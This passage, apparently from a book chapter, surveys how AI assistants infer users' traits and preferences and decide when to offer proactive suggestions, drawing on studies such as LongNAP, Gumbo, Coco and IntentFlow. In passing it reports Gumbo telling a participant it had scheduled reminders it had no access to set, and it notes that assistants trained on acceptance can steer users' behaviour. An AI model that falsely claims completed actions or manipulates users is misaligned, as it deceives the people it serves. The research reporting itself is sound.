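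A guess about someone's personality is harder to check than a guess about their home town, which can be compared with their address. *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations* (Soni, Chitale and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of assessing writers' psychological traits from a language model's hidden states, which are the numbers the model computes while processing their text. Other researchers have used hidden states to study what a model infers about its user.

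### Looking for the user inside the model

To study what a model has inferred about a user, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's hidden states. For example, they test whether the probe can recover a user's known age group from those states. Viegas (2024) presented a probe that recognised users of lower socioeconomic status with 97% accuracy, along with similar results for gender, age and education. Viegas also noted that when the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" makes the probe predict a wealthy user, the probe may simply be detecting the word "Rolls-Royce".

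Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this doubt on the published probes of the same four attributes. A classifier that used only short sequences from the conversation's text, and had no access to the hidden states, was right 92–98% of the time. The probes scored 94–98%. Garg proposes measuring how much of the remaining gap a probe closes:

U = (probe score − text-only score) / (best possible score − text-only score)

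If text alone scores 95% and the probe scores 96%, U is 0.2, because the probe closes only a fifth of the remaining gap to 100%. These conversations were role-plays written to reveal the attributes, so the text left little gap to close. Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out an internal picture of the user.

A more convincing test is whether the model's supposed picture of the user changes its answers. *It's How You Ask* (2026) compared prompts in writing styles associated with men and with women, and added men's or women's names as sign-offs. Inside a small Llama model, probes detected the style reliably but the gender of the name only weakly. Only the style affected the answers. An assistant may therefore treat users differently because of how they write, even if they never mention their gender. But style is a property of the text, so the model could respond to it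 without representing the writer as a man or a woman.

*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief by what the model does next. If a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan. The researchers trained a decoder, a second language model that receives the first model's hidden states and answers questions about them. On real conversations, the decoder named the user's gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the first model, Llama, directly. The decoder's answer matched the gender Llama assumed in its later answers 73% of the time. The decoder was therefore better at identifying what Llama assumed than what was true, as a tool for detecting wrong inferences should be.

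The researchers also altered the hidden states to change the decoded attribute and checked whether Llama's answers changed too. They could control the answers reliably only with a decoder that read every layer of the model, although one middle layer was often enough to decode the attribute.

In real conversations, the researchers tested only gender, because they found no neutral questions for other attributes. Even for gender, many questions failed. For example, when they asked Llama to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman. A decoder may work well for attributes that are obvious from a conversation but much less well for subtle ones.

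*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, makes the decoder's answers easier to check. The system reduces the hidden states at each token to 16 active concepts out of 32,768, and the decoder receives only those. In one example, the model had received a hint that the user was male, and the active concepts included the names Jeff and Luis. A person can inspect these concepts, though they take some interpretation. All these methods require access to a model's hidden states, which companies rarely give to users of commercial assistants.

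### Why wrong inferences are hard to notice

Suppose Ana's assistant has wrongly stored that her sister lives in Madrid. When Ana next plans a visit, it suggests flights to Madrid. She notices the mistake at once and can look for the note and correct it.

If the assistant leaves out direct flights because it wrongly infers that Ana is short of money, nothing on the screen is false. She would have to know which flights are missing to suspect a problem. She never told the assistant anything about her finances, so she has no reason to check what it has recorded about them.

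Her behaviour may then appear to confirm the mistake. If she sees only flights with long connections, she will book one, and the assistant will count another cheap booking as evidence. A system that raises its confidence after each similar observation, as GUM did with the ice cream recipes, could grow more certain of the mistake because of its own filtering.

Letting users read the assistant's inferences helps, but not always enough. Participants in the five-day test could easily trace factual propositions about their work to particular websites, files or messages. They had more trouble tracing judgements, such as the proposition that one of them was unhappy with their job. GUM keeps the observations and reasoning behind each proposition, so in principle Ana could trace "money is tight" to her bookings and see that the reasoning leaves out her employer's cap on expenses. One participant preferred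 to hide judgements about their abilities, even accurate ones, and see only the suggestions. That would be more comfortable, but users would lose the easiest way to catch an error.

If the inference exists only in the model's hidden states, Ana has no entry to open or delete. She could ask the assistant what it assumes about her, but its answer may not match the assumptions behind its advice. She could also change one detail of her request, for example by saying that her employer is paying, and see whether the assistant suggests direct flights again. This test works only if she already suspects which assumption is wrong.

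## How a user's choices are predicted

An assistant can predict that Ana will book another cheap connection without knowing why she avoids direct flights. For that it needs a choice model, and the standard one fits on a single line:

P(i) = exp(b · uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(b · uⱼ)

P(i) is the probability that the user picks option i, and uᵢ is that option's utility, a number for how attractive it is to this user. The function exp raises the constant e, about 2.72, to the given power, so every option gets a positive score. Dividing by the total over all the options makes the probabilities add up to 1. The constant b sets how closely choices follow the utilities, and Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) call it the rationality constant in *Human irrationality*. When b is 0, every option is equally likely, and when b is very large, the user almost always picks the option with the highest utility.

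Suppose Ana is choosing between two flights, with utilities 2 and 1, and b is 1. She books the better one with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or 7.39 / 10.11, which is 73%. If b were 3, the probability would be 95%.

The probability depends only on the gap between the utilities, so utilities of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. Doubling b has the same effect as doubling every utility, so we can't tell from choices alone whether Ana has strong preferences and chooses carelessly or has mild ones and chooses carefully. Developers usually set b to 1, and the utilities then reflect both how strong a user's preferences are and how carefully the user chooses.

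### Fitting the utilities to past choices

Nobody can observe a utility directly, so the software infers it from the user's choices. It usually treats utility as a weighted sum of features, such as price and travel time, and searches for the weights that make those choices most probable.

For example, Ana often chooses between a slow flight and one that is two hours faster. When the faster flight costs €40 more, she takes it 73% of the time. When it costs €80 more, she takes it half the time. In the formula, 73% means a utility gap of 1 and 50% means no gap, so adding €40 to the price lowers the flight's utility by 1 unit. Since the gap is zero at €80, saving two hours is worth €80 to her, or 2 units. The model can also predict a choice that isn't in its data. A flight that saves three hours for €60 more has an advantage of 1.5 units, so she should take it 82% of the time.

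Ana travels only every few weeks and flights differ in many ways, so a system that learned only from her would have too little data. Recommender systems therefore also use the choices of similar people, as GroupLens did with news readers. The formula also predicts poorly when two options are nearly identical. If the better flight in the first example is listed twice, under two airlines' flight numbers, the predicted chance that Ana books it rises from 73% to 84%, although she has no new option.

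### Reward models for one person

Chatbot developers predict which answers people will prefer by training a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score, because answers have no listed attributes such as price and travel time. They train it on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. In the usual method, the scores replace utilities in the choice formula, and training adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the answers people preferred. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

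Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a single reward model for everyone serves an average user who may not exist. Suppose 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats. In the choice formula, this split corresponds to a score gap of only 0.4, but a chatbot that always gives the higher-scoring answer will be direct with everyone. An even split is also a problem, because two groups with strong opposite preferences produce a gap of zero, just as users with no preference would.

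A personal reward model can split the score into two parts:

score(user, answer) = shared(answer) + personal(user, answer)

The shared part covers qualities that nearly everyone values, such as accuracy, and the system learns it from all users. It needs Ana's own comparisons only for the personal part, so it can learn her preferences from fewer of them. Another approach gives each user an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for people with similar preferences. A third trains a small set of extra weights for each person.

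Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% for personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalisation tasks. That figure covers several kinds of personalisation, so we can't tell from it how well personal reward models predict what someone will prefer. Preferences also change with the situation. Ana may want a full comparison of hotels on a Sunday afternoon but only one recommendation when stranded at an airport. A personal score that leaves out the situation will be wrong on one of those occasions.

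### Predicting the next two minutes on a phone

The choice formula needs a list of options, but a person with a phone could do almost anything next. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, March 2026) introduced LongNAP, a language model trained to describe the user's next actions in words, without a list.

Their data came from an earlier study that had recorded people's phone screens. They used four weeks of screenshots from 20 users in March and April 2021, covering about 1,800 hours of screen time. A model that can process images turned the 1.9 million screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions, such as opening an app or scrolling through a page. These descriptions contain errors, partly because the recordings did not include taps or typing.

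LongNAP receives the last 16 actions and predicts the next eight, which cover about two minutes at the average pace. Shaikh and colleagues give the example of a researcher who has just opened critical reviews of a paper. LongNAP first writes a brief guess, for example that the user may revise the paper. It uses this text to search a memory of earlier observations and its own earlier reasoning. The search returns notes that this person procrastinates, prefers the messaging app Slack and delegates work to co-authors. LongNAP then revises its reasoning and predicts that the user will look at the experiment results, open Slack and message the co-authors about the remaining work.

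LongNAP is trained by comparing its predictions with what the user did next. It makes four attempts at each prediction, and another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, scores each from 0 to 1 for similarity to the user's real actions. Training then makes the reasoning and searches behind the better attempts more likely. LongNAP also saves the reasoning behind the best attempt to memory.

The researchers trained a separate LongNAP for each person on two weeks of data and tested it on the fourth week. It scored 0.38 on average, 79% higher than the same underlying model after ordinary training on the user's actions (0.21) and 39% higher than Gemini when it could look up the user's history (0.27). In a test on five of the users, the score fell to 0.30 without the reasoning and 0.32 without the memory search. When the researchers trained one LongNAP on ten people and tested it on others, its lead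 over Gemini shrank to 13%, which means that much of the benefit came from training on the particular person.

An average of 0.38 is hard to interpret, so Shaikh and colleagues also counted the predictions that scored at least 0.5. A score of 0.5 roughly means that a prediction has the right activities but gets some details or steps wrong. LongNAP reached this level 17.1% of the time. They measured its confidence by drawing 20 predictions for the same moment and checking how much the predictions agreed. In the most confident tenth of cases, 26% of predictions were a good match for what the user did.

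About three in four confident predictions therefore still failed, which is far too many for an assistant that acts without asking. But LongNAP is built on a small model by current standards, and its scores were still rising when the training budget ran out. The same Gemini model supplied both the training reward and the test scores, so LongNAP may partly have learned what Gemini rates highly. When two of the researchers compared predictions in pairs by hand, LongNAP's won 79% of the time, which suggests that this effect doesn't explain the whole gain.

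Some people were also much easier to predict than others. LongNAP scored 0.46 for one user who did little on the phone except fill in online surveys, but Gemini scored nearly as high, at 0.42. For the least predictable user, LongNAP scored only 0.30.

### Simulated individuals

Some researchers test a broader kind of prediction with digital twins, which are language models that receive information about a real person and answer new questions as that person would. In 2024, Park and colleagues built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and had them answer the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. People don't always repeat their own answers, so the researchers divided each twin's accuracy by the person's consistency when retaking the survey. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the twins scored 0.83 on this scale, while twins given only demographic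 information scored 0.74. The interview-based twins did worse on economic games, at 0.66.

Park and colleagues did not publish their interviews, but a later dataset, Twin-2K-500, is public. It covers just over 2,000 Americans. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes its split into 500 questions that a twin may see and 88 that it must predict. The twins predicted about 72% of the answers correctly, or 0.88 when corrected for participants' consistency, which implies that participants repeated only about 82% of their own answers.

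However, in a large set of tests reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model with no information about the person. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones averaged 0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. Accuracy can be high even when the correlation is low. If 80% of travellers prefer an aisle seat, a twin that always answers "aisle" will be right 80% of the time, even though its answer doesn't depend on anything about Ana.

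*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same problem in November with personality questionnaires. The researchers gave language models samples of people's writing and asked them to predict those people's answers. Many models had a low average error because they stayed close to how people usually score or to their own default answers. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits. Newer models may do better, but a fair test of any model of Ana's choices has to compare it with a prediction that ignores her, preferably on occasions when she does something unusual.

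### What people do and what they want

Suppose the assistant passes that test and predicts Ana's bookings almost perfectly. Its model includes her tendency to take the first flight on the list late at night. The choice formula represents this with one extra number, a bonus added to the first flight's utility after 11 p.m. Say the best flight has a utility of 2, and the first flight has a utility of 1 plus a bonus of 2. The first flight's total after 11 p.m. is then 3, so she books it 73% of the time.

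The bonus has at least two possible explanations. Ana may like to get bookings over with, so saving time is part of what she wants, and the assistant should show her one flight and a button to book it. Or she may be tired and choosing badly, in which case the assistant should hold the fare and ask her again in the morning. Both explanations predict the same choices, even though they call for opposite kinds of help. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that LongNAP has this problem, since someone who habitually procrastinates may not want an assistant that helps them do it.

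*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that more data can't by itself determine what a person wants. The paper models a person as two components. The reward function, R, records how much the person wants each possible action in each situation. The planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour and includes every bias and lapse. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Even if the observer knew what the person would do in every possible situation, any reward function would fit, because some planner would turn it into that same behaviour. The table applies this to Ana, and every row predicts the same bookings.

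| Explanation | What Ana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Taste for speed | To finish booking quickly | Sensibly |
| Tiredness | The flight that suits her best | Badly, late at night |
| Pure habit | Nothing | By a fixed routine |
| Perfect success | To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| Perfect failure | The opposite of what she does | Always as badly as possible |

The last three explanations are absurd, and scientists normally dismiss such ideas by preferring the simplest theory that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this method fails here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The program for "pure habit" contains a description of Ana's behaviour and almost nothing else, and the other two absurd explanations add only a line or so. The tiredness explanation takes a longer program because it also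 has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. Any explanation is also about as simple as its mirror image, in which Ana wants the opposite and acts against what she wants.

They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, or beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake, that can't come from behaviour alone. Economists who study choice data have reached a similar view. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) gives an example in which the same overall pattern of choices fits either a population of rational people with two opposite tastes or one in which everyone shares a moderate taste but half choose irrationally. A policy that helps the first population could harm the second.

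The simplicity argument is open to challenge. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are simple, but only argue informally that the sensible one is more complex. A similar argument would apply to physics, where we could replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens, yet the search for simple theories has worked well there. Perhaps the simplest program that behaves like Ana contains her wants and her tiredness as separate parts. Even so, the mirror image would be only a few symbols longer, which is too small a difference to rely on when deciding whether to help someone or hinder them.

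People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes, so an assistant may still be able to learn what Ana wants. The theorem shows only that her behaviour isn't enough. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) compares the task to machine learning with a few labelled examples, where the labels are normative assumptions. For Ana, one label might be that what she says when rested counts for more than what she does at midnight.

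Another response is to learn people's biases from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people planned routes through a small grid, including people who gave in to nearby temptations or misjudged risks. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the system already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. Learning the biases helped compared with assuming the wrong ones, but the network's planning errors outweighed this benefit. The researchers recommend combining data with what psychologists know about human biases.

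Chan and colleagues found that biases can even make it easier to infer what a person wants. In one of their driving examples, a far-sighted driver behaves the same way whether or not they care about speed, so an observer can't tell if they do. A short-sighted driver who cares about speed starts to overtake, which reveals the preference. Similarly, if the assistant knows that Ana takes the first option when she is tired, but one tired night she scrolls past six flights to find an aisle seat, it can conclude that the seat matters a great deal to her.

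The benefit depends on modelling the right kind of bias. When Chan and colleagues treated systematically biased people as rational apart from random slips, as the choice formula does, the inferences were sometimes worse than if they had ignored the behaviour. Modelling the right type of bias improved the inferences, even when its strength was slightly off. All of these results come from simulations, where the researchers could check the inferences against wants they had specified themselves, which isn't possible with real people.

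### When longer use means less benefit

The same gap affects companies that measure success by how much people use a product. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

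Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective one. Suppose Ana is scrolling through travel deals. After each deal, her reflective self wants to see another with probability q. Once it has had enough, her impulsive self may keep her scrolling anyway, with probability p after each deal. Deals are worth v on average while she is still interested and nothing afterwards, and each one takes time that she could have spent on something worth W. The expected length of her session, T, and its expected value to her reflective self, S, are

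T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the deals she wanted to see, and the second covers the ones she saw because she couldn't stop. The table uses v = 3 and W = 1.

| Deals shown to Ana | q | p | Session length | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 deals | 4 |
| More interesting | 0.8 | 0 | 5 deals | 10 |
| Harder to stop | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 deals | 1 |
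| Harder still | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 deals | 0 |

An operator that sees only the session length can't tell the second row from the third. Both changes lengthen the session from 2 deals to 5, but one more than doubles its value to Ana and the other removes three quarters of it. If the operator keeps making it harder to stop scrolling through the deals, usage climbs until the visit is worth nothing to her. Past that point she stops coming, and the operator sees its most engaged user suddenly quit. This happens even if the operator cares only about Ana's welfare, because it mistakes usage for benefit. An assistant that learns from accepted and dismissed suggestions can make the same mistake, and if its training rewards acceptance, it also has an influence incentive.

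Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to tell the cases apart. The operator could ask users how long they had meant to stay. In the third row, Ana would say she had meant to look at 2 deals, though she saw 5. The operator could also check whether people are happier after longer sessions. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, so the researchers would use them to find out where engagement is a reliable guide and where it isn't. Reducing unwanted time shouldn't become the goal, because a product that nobody uses would meet it.

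*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) models people's choices by giving each item two values, enrichment (its lasting benefit) and temptation (its immediate appeal). It assumes that people weigh enrichment more heavily when they rate an item than when they choose it, so a system can estimate both values by comparing ratings with choices. For example, a film that people often choose but rate poorly is probably tempting. Recommending only the most enriching items doesn't work, because people may not choose them. One of the three researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do. Their system therefore recommends the items likely to bring the most enrichment given what the user will actually choose. In simulations and on a public set of film ratings,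 it did better than systems that ignored temptation, but neither test measured whether real users ended up better off.

Showing several options may also reduce the conflict between engagement and benefit to users. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, 2024) finds that optimising for engagement can greatly reduce how much users benefit, but that a platform can learn what people value by placing a few riskier items beside popular ones, with little loss of engagement.

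Each of these remedies depends on a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that what people want on reflection is what they really want, and Anwar and colleagues trust ratings more than choices. Both assumptions are reasonable but can fail. For example, someone may give a worthy documentary five stars because they wish they enjoyed it. Ana's assistant could ask her the next morning whether she is happy with the flight she booked at midnight. If she regularly regrets these bookings, tiredness becomes the better explanation for them, provided we accept that her judgement in the morning should count for more than her choice at midnight.

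## How an assistant decides when to make a suggestion

An assistant that knows what Ana wants still has to decide whether to interrupt her. A message about a cheap flight to Lisbon could save her money, but it could also arrive while she is presenting to a client. Eric Horvitz, of the Lumière project, published a general rule for such decisions in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), and the Gumbo assistant uses a version of it.

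### Horvitz's rule

The rule compares the average result of making a suggestion with that of staying silent. It uses four numbers: the probability p that the user wants the suggestion, its benefit B if she does, the harm F of a needless interruption, and the harm M of staying silent when she wanted help.

| | Ana wants the suggestion (probability p) | Ana doesn't want it (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
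| Make the suggestion | She gains B | She loses F |
| Stay silent | She loses M | Nothing changes |

On average, making the suggestion is worth pB − (1 − p)F to her, and staying silent is worth −pM. The assistant should therefore interrupt when

pB − (1 − p)F > −pM

Collecting the terms that contain p gives p(B + F + M) > F, or

p > F / (B + F + M)

Suppose that for the Lisbon flight B is 6, F is 3 and M is 1. M is small because it should cover only losses not already included in B, such as Ana's loss of trust if she learns that the assistant saw the fare and didn't tell her. The threshold is 3 / (6 + 3 + 1), or 0.30, so the assistant should message her if there is more than a 30% chance that she wants the offer.

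If the assistant wrongly estimates F as 1, the threshold falls to 1 / (6 + 1 + 1), or 0.125, so it makes an offer when p = 0.2. The assistant calculates that the offer is worth 0.4 and silence is worth −0.2. But Ana's real F is 3, so the offer is worth 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 3, or −1.2. Each offer like this leaves her 1 unit worse off on average than silence would, although the assistant applied the rule correctly and had the right value for p.

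The costs and benefits have always been the hard part to estimate, because developers needed a separate model for them. Shaikh and colleagues use a language model instead. For each new proposition about the user, Gumbo generates five possible suggestions and estimates how likely the user is to find each one valuable. It then gives the language model what it knows about the user and asks it to estimate B, F and M. This works from the first day, but the researchers did not check the estimates against how much interruptions actually disrupt people.

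### Why reasonable suggestions add up to too many

Shaikh and colleagues found that too many suggestions still passed the threshold. They attribute this to the rule treating each suggestion as independent. If Gumbo had ten offers for Ana, each with a 35% chance of being wanted, all ten would pass her threshold of 30% and she could receive them within a minute.

The tenth message would annoy her more than the first. Suppose F rises by 1 for each suggestion she has received in the past hour. The threshold is then 0.30 for the first offer, 0.36 (4/11) for the second and 0.42 (5/12) for the third, so the assistant sends only the first of the ten. The benefit can also shrink, because if two of the offers are flights for the same free weekend, she can take only one.

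Gumbo uses a simpler fix. It removes suggestions whose wording repeats earlier ones and shows at most one per minute. A rate limit is useful because it holds even when the estimate of F is badly wrong, but this one still allows 480 suggestions in an eight-hour day. A limit also doesn't pick the best suggestions, since a mediocre one may use up the slot just before a good one arrives.

The five people who let the General User Model observe their screens also tried Gumbo, which made suggestions on the last four of the five days. They rated a quarter of these 6 or 7 out of 7. Another fifth were promising, but Gumbo failed to carry them out. For example, it told one participant that it had scheduled reminders, although it had no access to notifications. Some of the poorer suggestions came too late, when the person was finishing the task or had already completed it.

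The user model also helped Gumbo hold back. One participant enjoyed planning trips, so Gumbo suggested a few changes to a honeymoon schedule instead of writing a new one. Two of the five participants wanted to keep using the system. However, nobody tested a version that timed suggestions differently, so we can't tell how much Horvitz's rule contributed.

### What interruptions cost programmers

How disruptive an interruption is also depends on when it comes. If F is 10 while Ana is in a meeting, the threshold for the Lisbon offer rises to 10/17, or about 0.59. If F is 1 just after she closes a booking site, the threshold falls to 0.125.

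Much of the evidence on timing comes from programming, where an assistant can see the work in the editor. Programmers need time to rebuild their train of thought after an interruption, so a message disrupts them more in the middle of a task than at a natural break. Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, had 18 programmers use three versions of an AI assistant. The first responded only to requests. The second also started conversations and edited code, at moments chosen to fit breaks in the work. The third did all this, and also showed its own cursor in the editor and could attach conversations to particular lines of code.

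Programmers understood the second version's responses faster than those of the version that waited for requests. But the second version disrupted their work, and they were less aware of what it was doing. The visible cursor and attached conversations reduced both problems. Some participants also felt they understood their own code less well and worried about maintaining it later, problems that measuring speed would not reveal.

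Across 398 unrequested offers, participants engaged with 53.3% and ignored 34.7%, while 12.1% were disruptive. About three quarters of the offers they didn't take up therefore did little visible harm. An ignored message may take only a glance and a disruptive one several minutes, but a single value of F treats them the same. If we treat engagement as a sign that the programmer wanted the offer, p is 0.533, and the average offer was worthwhile unless F was more than 1.14 times the sum of B and M. This estimate of p is generous, because a programmer can engage with a suggestion and then find it useless.

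*Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised experiment in which a chat assistant offered programmers expandable one-line summaries of possible fixes and features. Programmers completed 12–18% more tasks with the proactive versions than with an ordinary chat assistant. When suggestions came more often, productivity still improved, but the share of participants who preferred the proactive assistant fell by half. An operator that looked only at completed tasks would keep the frequent suggestions, even though they made the assistant less popular. The task counts can't show whether the programmers' dislike reflected a real harm, such as fatigue.

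People can also set the timing themselves. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) describes customisable writing assistants, which the researchers tested in a diary study. Events prompt the software to check whether help might be relevant, and more specific conditions determine whether to help and how. For Ana, the event could be a fare drop, and the conditions could be that the weekend is free and she isn't in a meeting. She doesn't have to assign a number to F, but she does have to foresee which situations will matter.

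### Learning from accepted, dismissed and missed suggestions

An assistant can instead use implicit feedback to learn when to offer help. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes a desktop assistant, Coco, that does this. Its observer is a language model that can process images and runs on the user's own computer. Every few seconds, the observer receives recent screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, and writes down what the user has been doing, what they are probably trying to achieve, whether to offer help, and why. If it decides to offer help, a separate and usually larger model prepares that help.

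Coco saves the observer's notes and periodically uses the General User Model's method to derive broader propositions from them. Before each decision, the observer receives its latest notes, the most relevant propositions and a record of how the user reacted to recent offers. It can take into account, for example, that Ana dismissed a similar offer ten minutes ago.

An offer first appears as a short pop-up with a button to accept help. Coco treats a click as a sign that the offer was right, and a dismissed or ignored pop-up as a sign that it was wrong. If it learned only from these reactions, it could gradually stop making offers, because making fewer avoids rejections and it gets no feedback to correct it when it offers nothing.

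Coco also searches its earlier notes for missed opportunities. Signs include the user repeating an operation, getting stuck or turning to an AI tool for help. Coco requires at least three supporting observations, then looks for the earliest moment when the need was clear. Suppose Ana copies fares from six airline sites into a spreadsheet and then asks a chatbot to compare them. Coco might label the third site as the point where it should have offered a comparison. This label is a guess, since Ana may have wanted to look through the fares herself first.

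For each decision it now considers wrong, Coco writes a corrected version of the observer's output. These corrections, together with the decisions that turned out well, become the training data. The researchers tested two ways of using them:

- **Prompt evolution** keeps a list of up to 50 written rules in the observer's prompt. A language model compares the observer's decisions with the training data and adds, rewrites or deletes rules.
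- **LoRA training** leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights for the user.

Ana could read and correct a rule such as "offer help when she is comparing fares, but not when she is checking a finished booking", which she couldn't do with the weights. When one of the researchers used Coco for a week, its rules became more specific. By the second day, it treated a visible "TODO" as a reason to offer help. By the fifth, it offered help only when the researcher was filling one in, not when they were scrolling through the document.

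Ten people then used the prompt-evolution version in their everyday work for a week. The researchers measured its timing with an F1 score, which combines two measures:

precision = helpful offers / all offers

recall = helpful offers / (helpful offers + missed opportunities)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose Coco makes Ana ten offers in a day. Ana finds four helpful, and she has to ask for help twice when Coco made no offer. Precision is 4/10, recall is 4/6 and F1 is 0.5. In the study, the average F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Six of the ten people scored zero on the first day because Coco made no offer they rated as helpful, but all six received helpful offers later.

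These scores are approximate. The researchers counted a thumbs-up as a helpful offer, a thumbs-down or an unopened pop-up as an unhelpful one, and a direct request while the assistant was silent as a missed opportunity. An unopened pop-up may only mean the person was looking elsewhere, which would make precision look worse than it was. When people wanted help but didn't ask, the missed opportunity wasn't counted, which makes recall look better than it was.

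The study also had no comparison group using a version of Coco that didn't learn, so part of the improvement may have come from people finding out what Coco was good for. One participant accepted its suggestion of quiz questions while studying and kept using them, and Coco then became better at offering them. The participant benefited, but the higher score partly reflects a habit that Coco had suggested. An assistant that trains on whether users accept its suggestions can therefore change the behaviour it is learning from.

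### Giving credit for silence

Shao and colleagues also built a synthetic benchmark, OSWorld-Persona, from recordings of long computer tasks. They gave a language model descriptions of four invented users, including one who likes to delegate repetitive work and one who prefers guidance when stuck, and the model judged when each of them would want help. Without adaptation, three observer models had F1 scores between 0.12 and 0.19. With the better of the two training methods, they scored between 0.35 and 0.48. The best adapted version of each model also outperformed the same model with the invented user's description in its prompt, which scored between 0.27 and 0.39.

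However, an assistant that offered help at every moment would score about 0.44 on this benchmark, based on the number of labels for each user. That is higher than the adapted score for two of the three models. The score is this high because one invented user wanted help at 192 of 237 test moments and F1 doesn't count correct silences. In the best run, Coco went from interrupting at 4.7% of the moments when no help was needed to 24.9%. A user who finds interruptions as disruptive as Ana does would notice this increase, though the researchers call it slight.

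*PASK* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses balanced accuracy, which does reward silence. It averages how often the assistant is right when the user needs help and how often it is right when the user doesn't. An assistant that always speaks or always stays silent can't score above 50%. By this measure, Coco's best run would improve from about 56% to 62%, a much smaller gain than under F1.

The IntentFlow model follows conversations, lectures and meetings as they happen. After each new piece of text, it stays silent, gives quick help such as explaining a term, or searches its memory of the user before deciding whether to give a fuller answer.

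The researchers tested IntentFlow and nine other models on 100 transcribed sessions. Many models were good at either helping or staying silent but not both:

| Model | Correct when help was needed | Correct when it wasn't | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.9% | 93.4% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66.5% | 88.0% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.3% | 78.3% | 80.8% |
| IntentFlow | 83.1% | 85.2% | 84.2% |

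These are small, fast models, and the strongest current ones would probably do better. The change in scores during a conversation may be more lasting evidence. Gemini 3 Flash scored 85.6% in the first four turns but only 70.8% by turns 57 to 60, mostly because it interrupted more often when it should have stayed silent. IntentFlow fell only from 86.1% to 81.8%. A test with short conversations would miss this problem, which matters for assistants that run all day.

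### Starting before there is any feedback

Six of Coco's ten users got nothing helpful on the first day, and in an ordinary product some of them might have switched it off. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* by training an assistant on simulated people first. They had GPT-4.1 write a week of activities for each of 1,000 invented Americans, react to suggestions on their behalf, and explain each reaction, for example by citing timing, communication style or how much control the person wanted to keep. They used the roughly 100,000 resulting examples to train a language model small enough to run on a phone.

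The assistant then adapts to its real user without further training of its weights. When the user rejects or ignores a suggestion, or rates it poorly, the software compares the model's hidden states for the rejected suggestion with those for the user's description of what they would have preferred. The difference gives a direction, v, for each of five kinds of preference. When the assistant next responds, the software shifts the hidden states, h, along these directions:

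h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α₅v₅

Each α sets the strength of one adjustment. It increases when the user repeats a complaint and gradually decreases when they stop, so the assistant can return to its original behaviour.

In simulations, the researchers measured how often the assistant's choice to speak or stay silent matched what the simulated user wanted. The untrained model matched 14% of the time, the trained one 82%, and the personally adapted one 88%. But GPT-4.1 had played the users in both training and testing. The adapted assistant matched only 55% of the time when Claude Sonnet 4 played them and 40% when Llama 3.1 70B did, while random choices would match about 50% of the time. The assistant had apparently learned GPT-4.1's simulation of when people want interruptions, which may differ from what real people want. Adding more simulated users wouldn't necessarily help, since performance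 improved between 10 and 100 users but not between 100 and 1,000.

The researchers also showed 34 real people short illustrated scenarios, each with a response from the personalised assistant and one from an ordinary baseline. Participants preferred the personalised response in 62% of comparisons. But the personalised responses reflected the preferences of invented users, not the participants' own, so this result is better evidence for the effect of the general training than for adaptation to an individual.

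The same people then went through ten more scenarios and rated each suggestion. Those whose assistant adapted to their ratings reported more trust and satisfaction than those whose assistant did not. Each of the three groups had only about 11 people, so the researchers present these results as descriptive. Participants with the adaptive assistant often said it became less disruptive over time, while several with the fixed version noticed that their ratings had no effect.

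### Preparing help without interrupting

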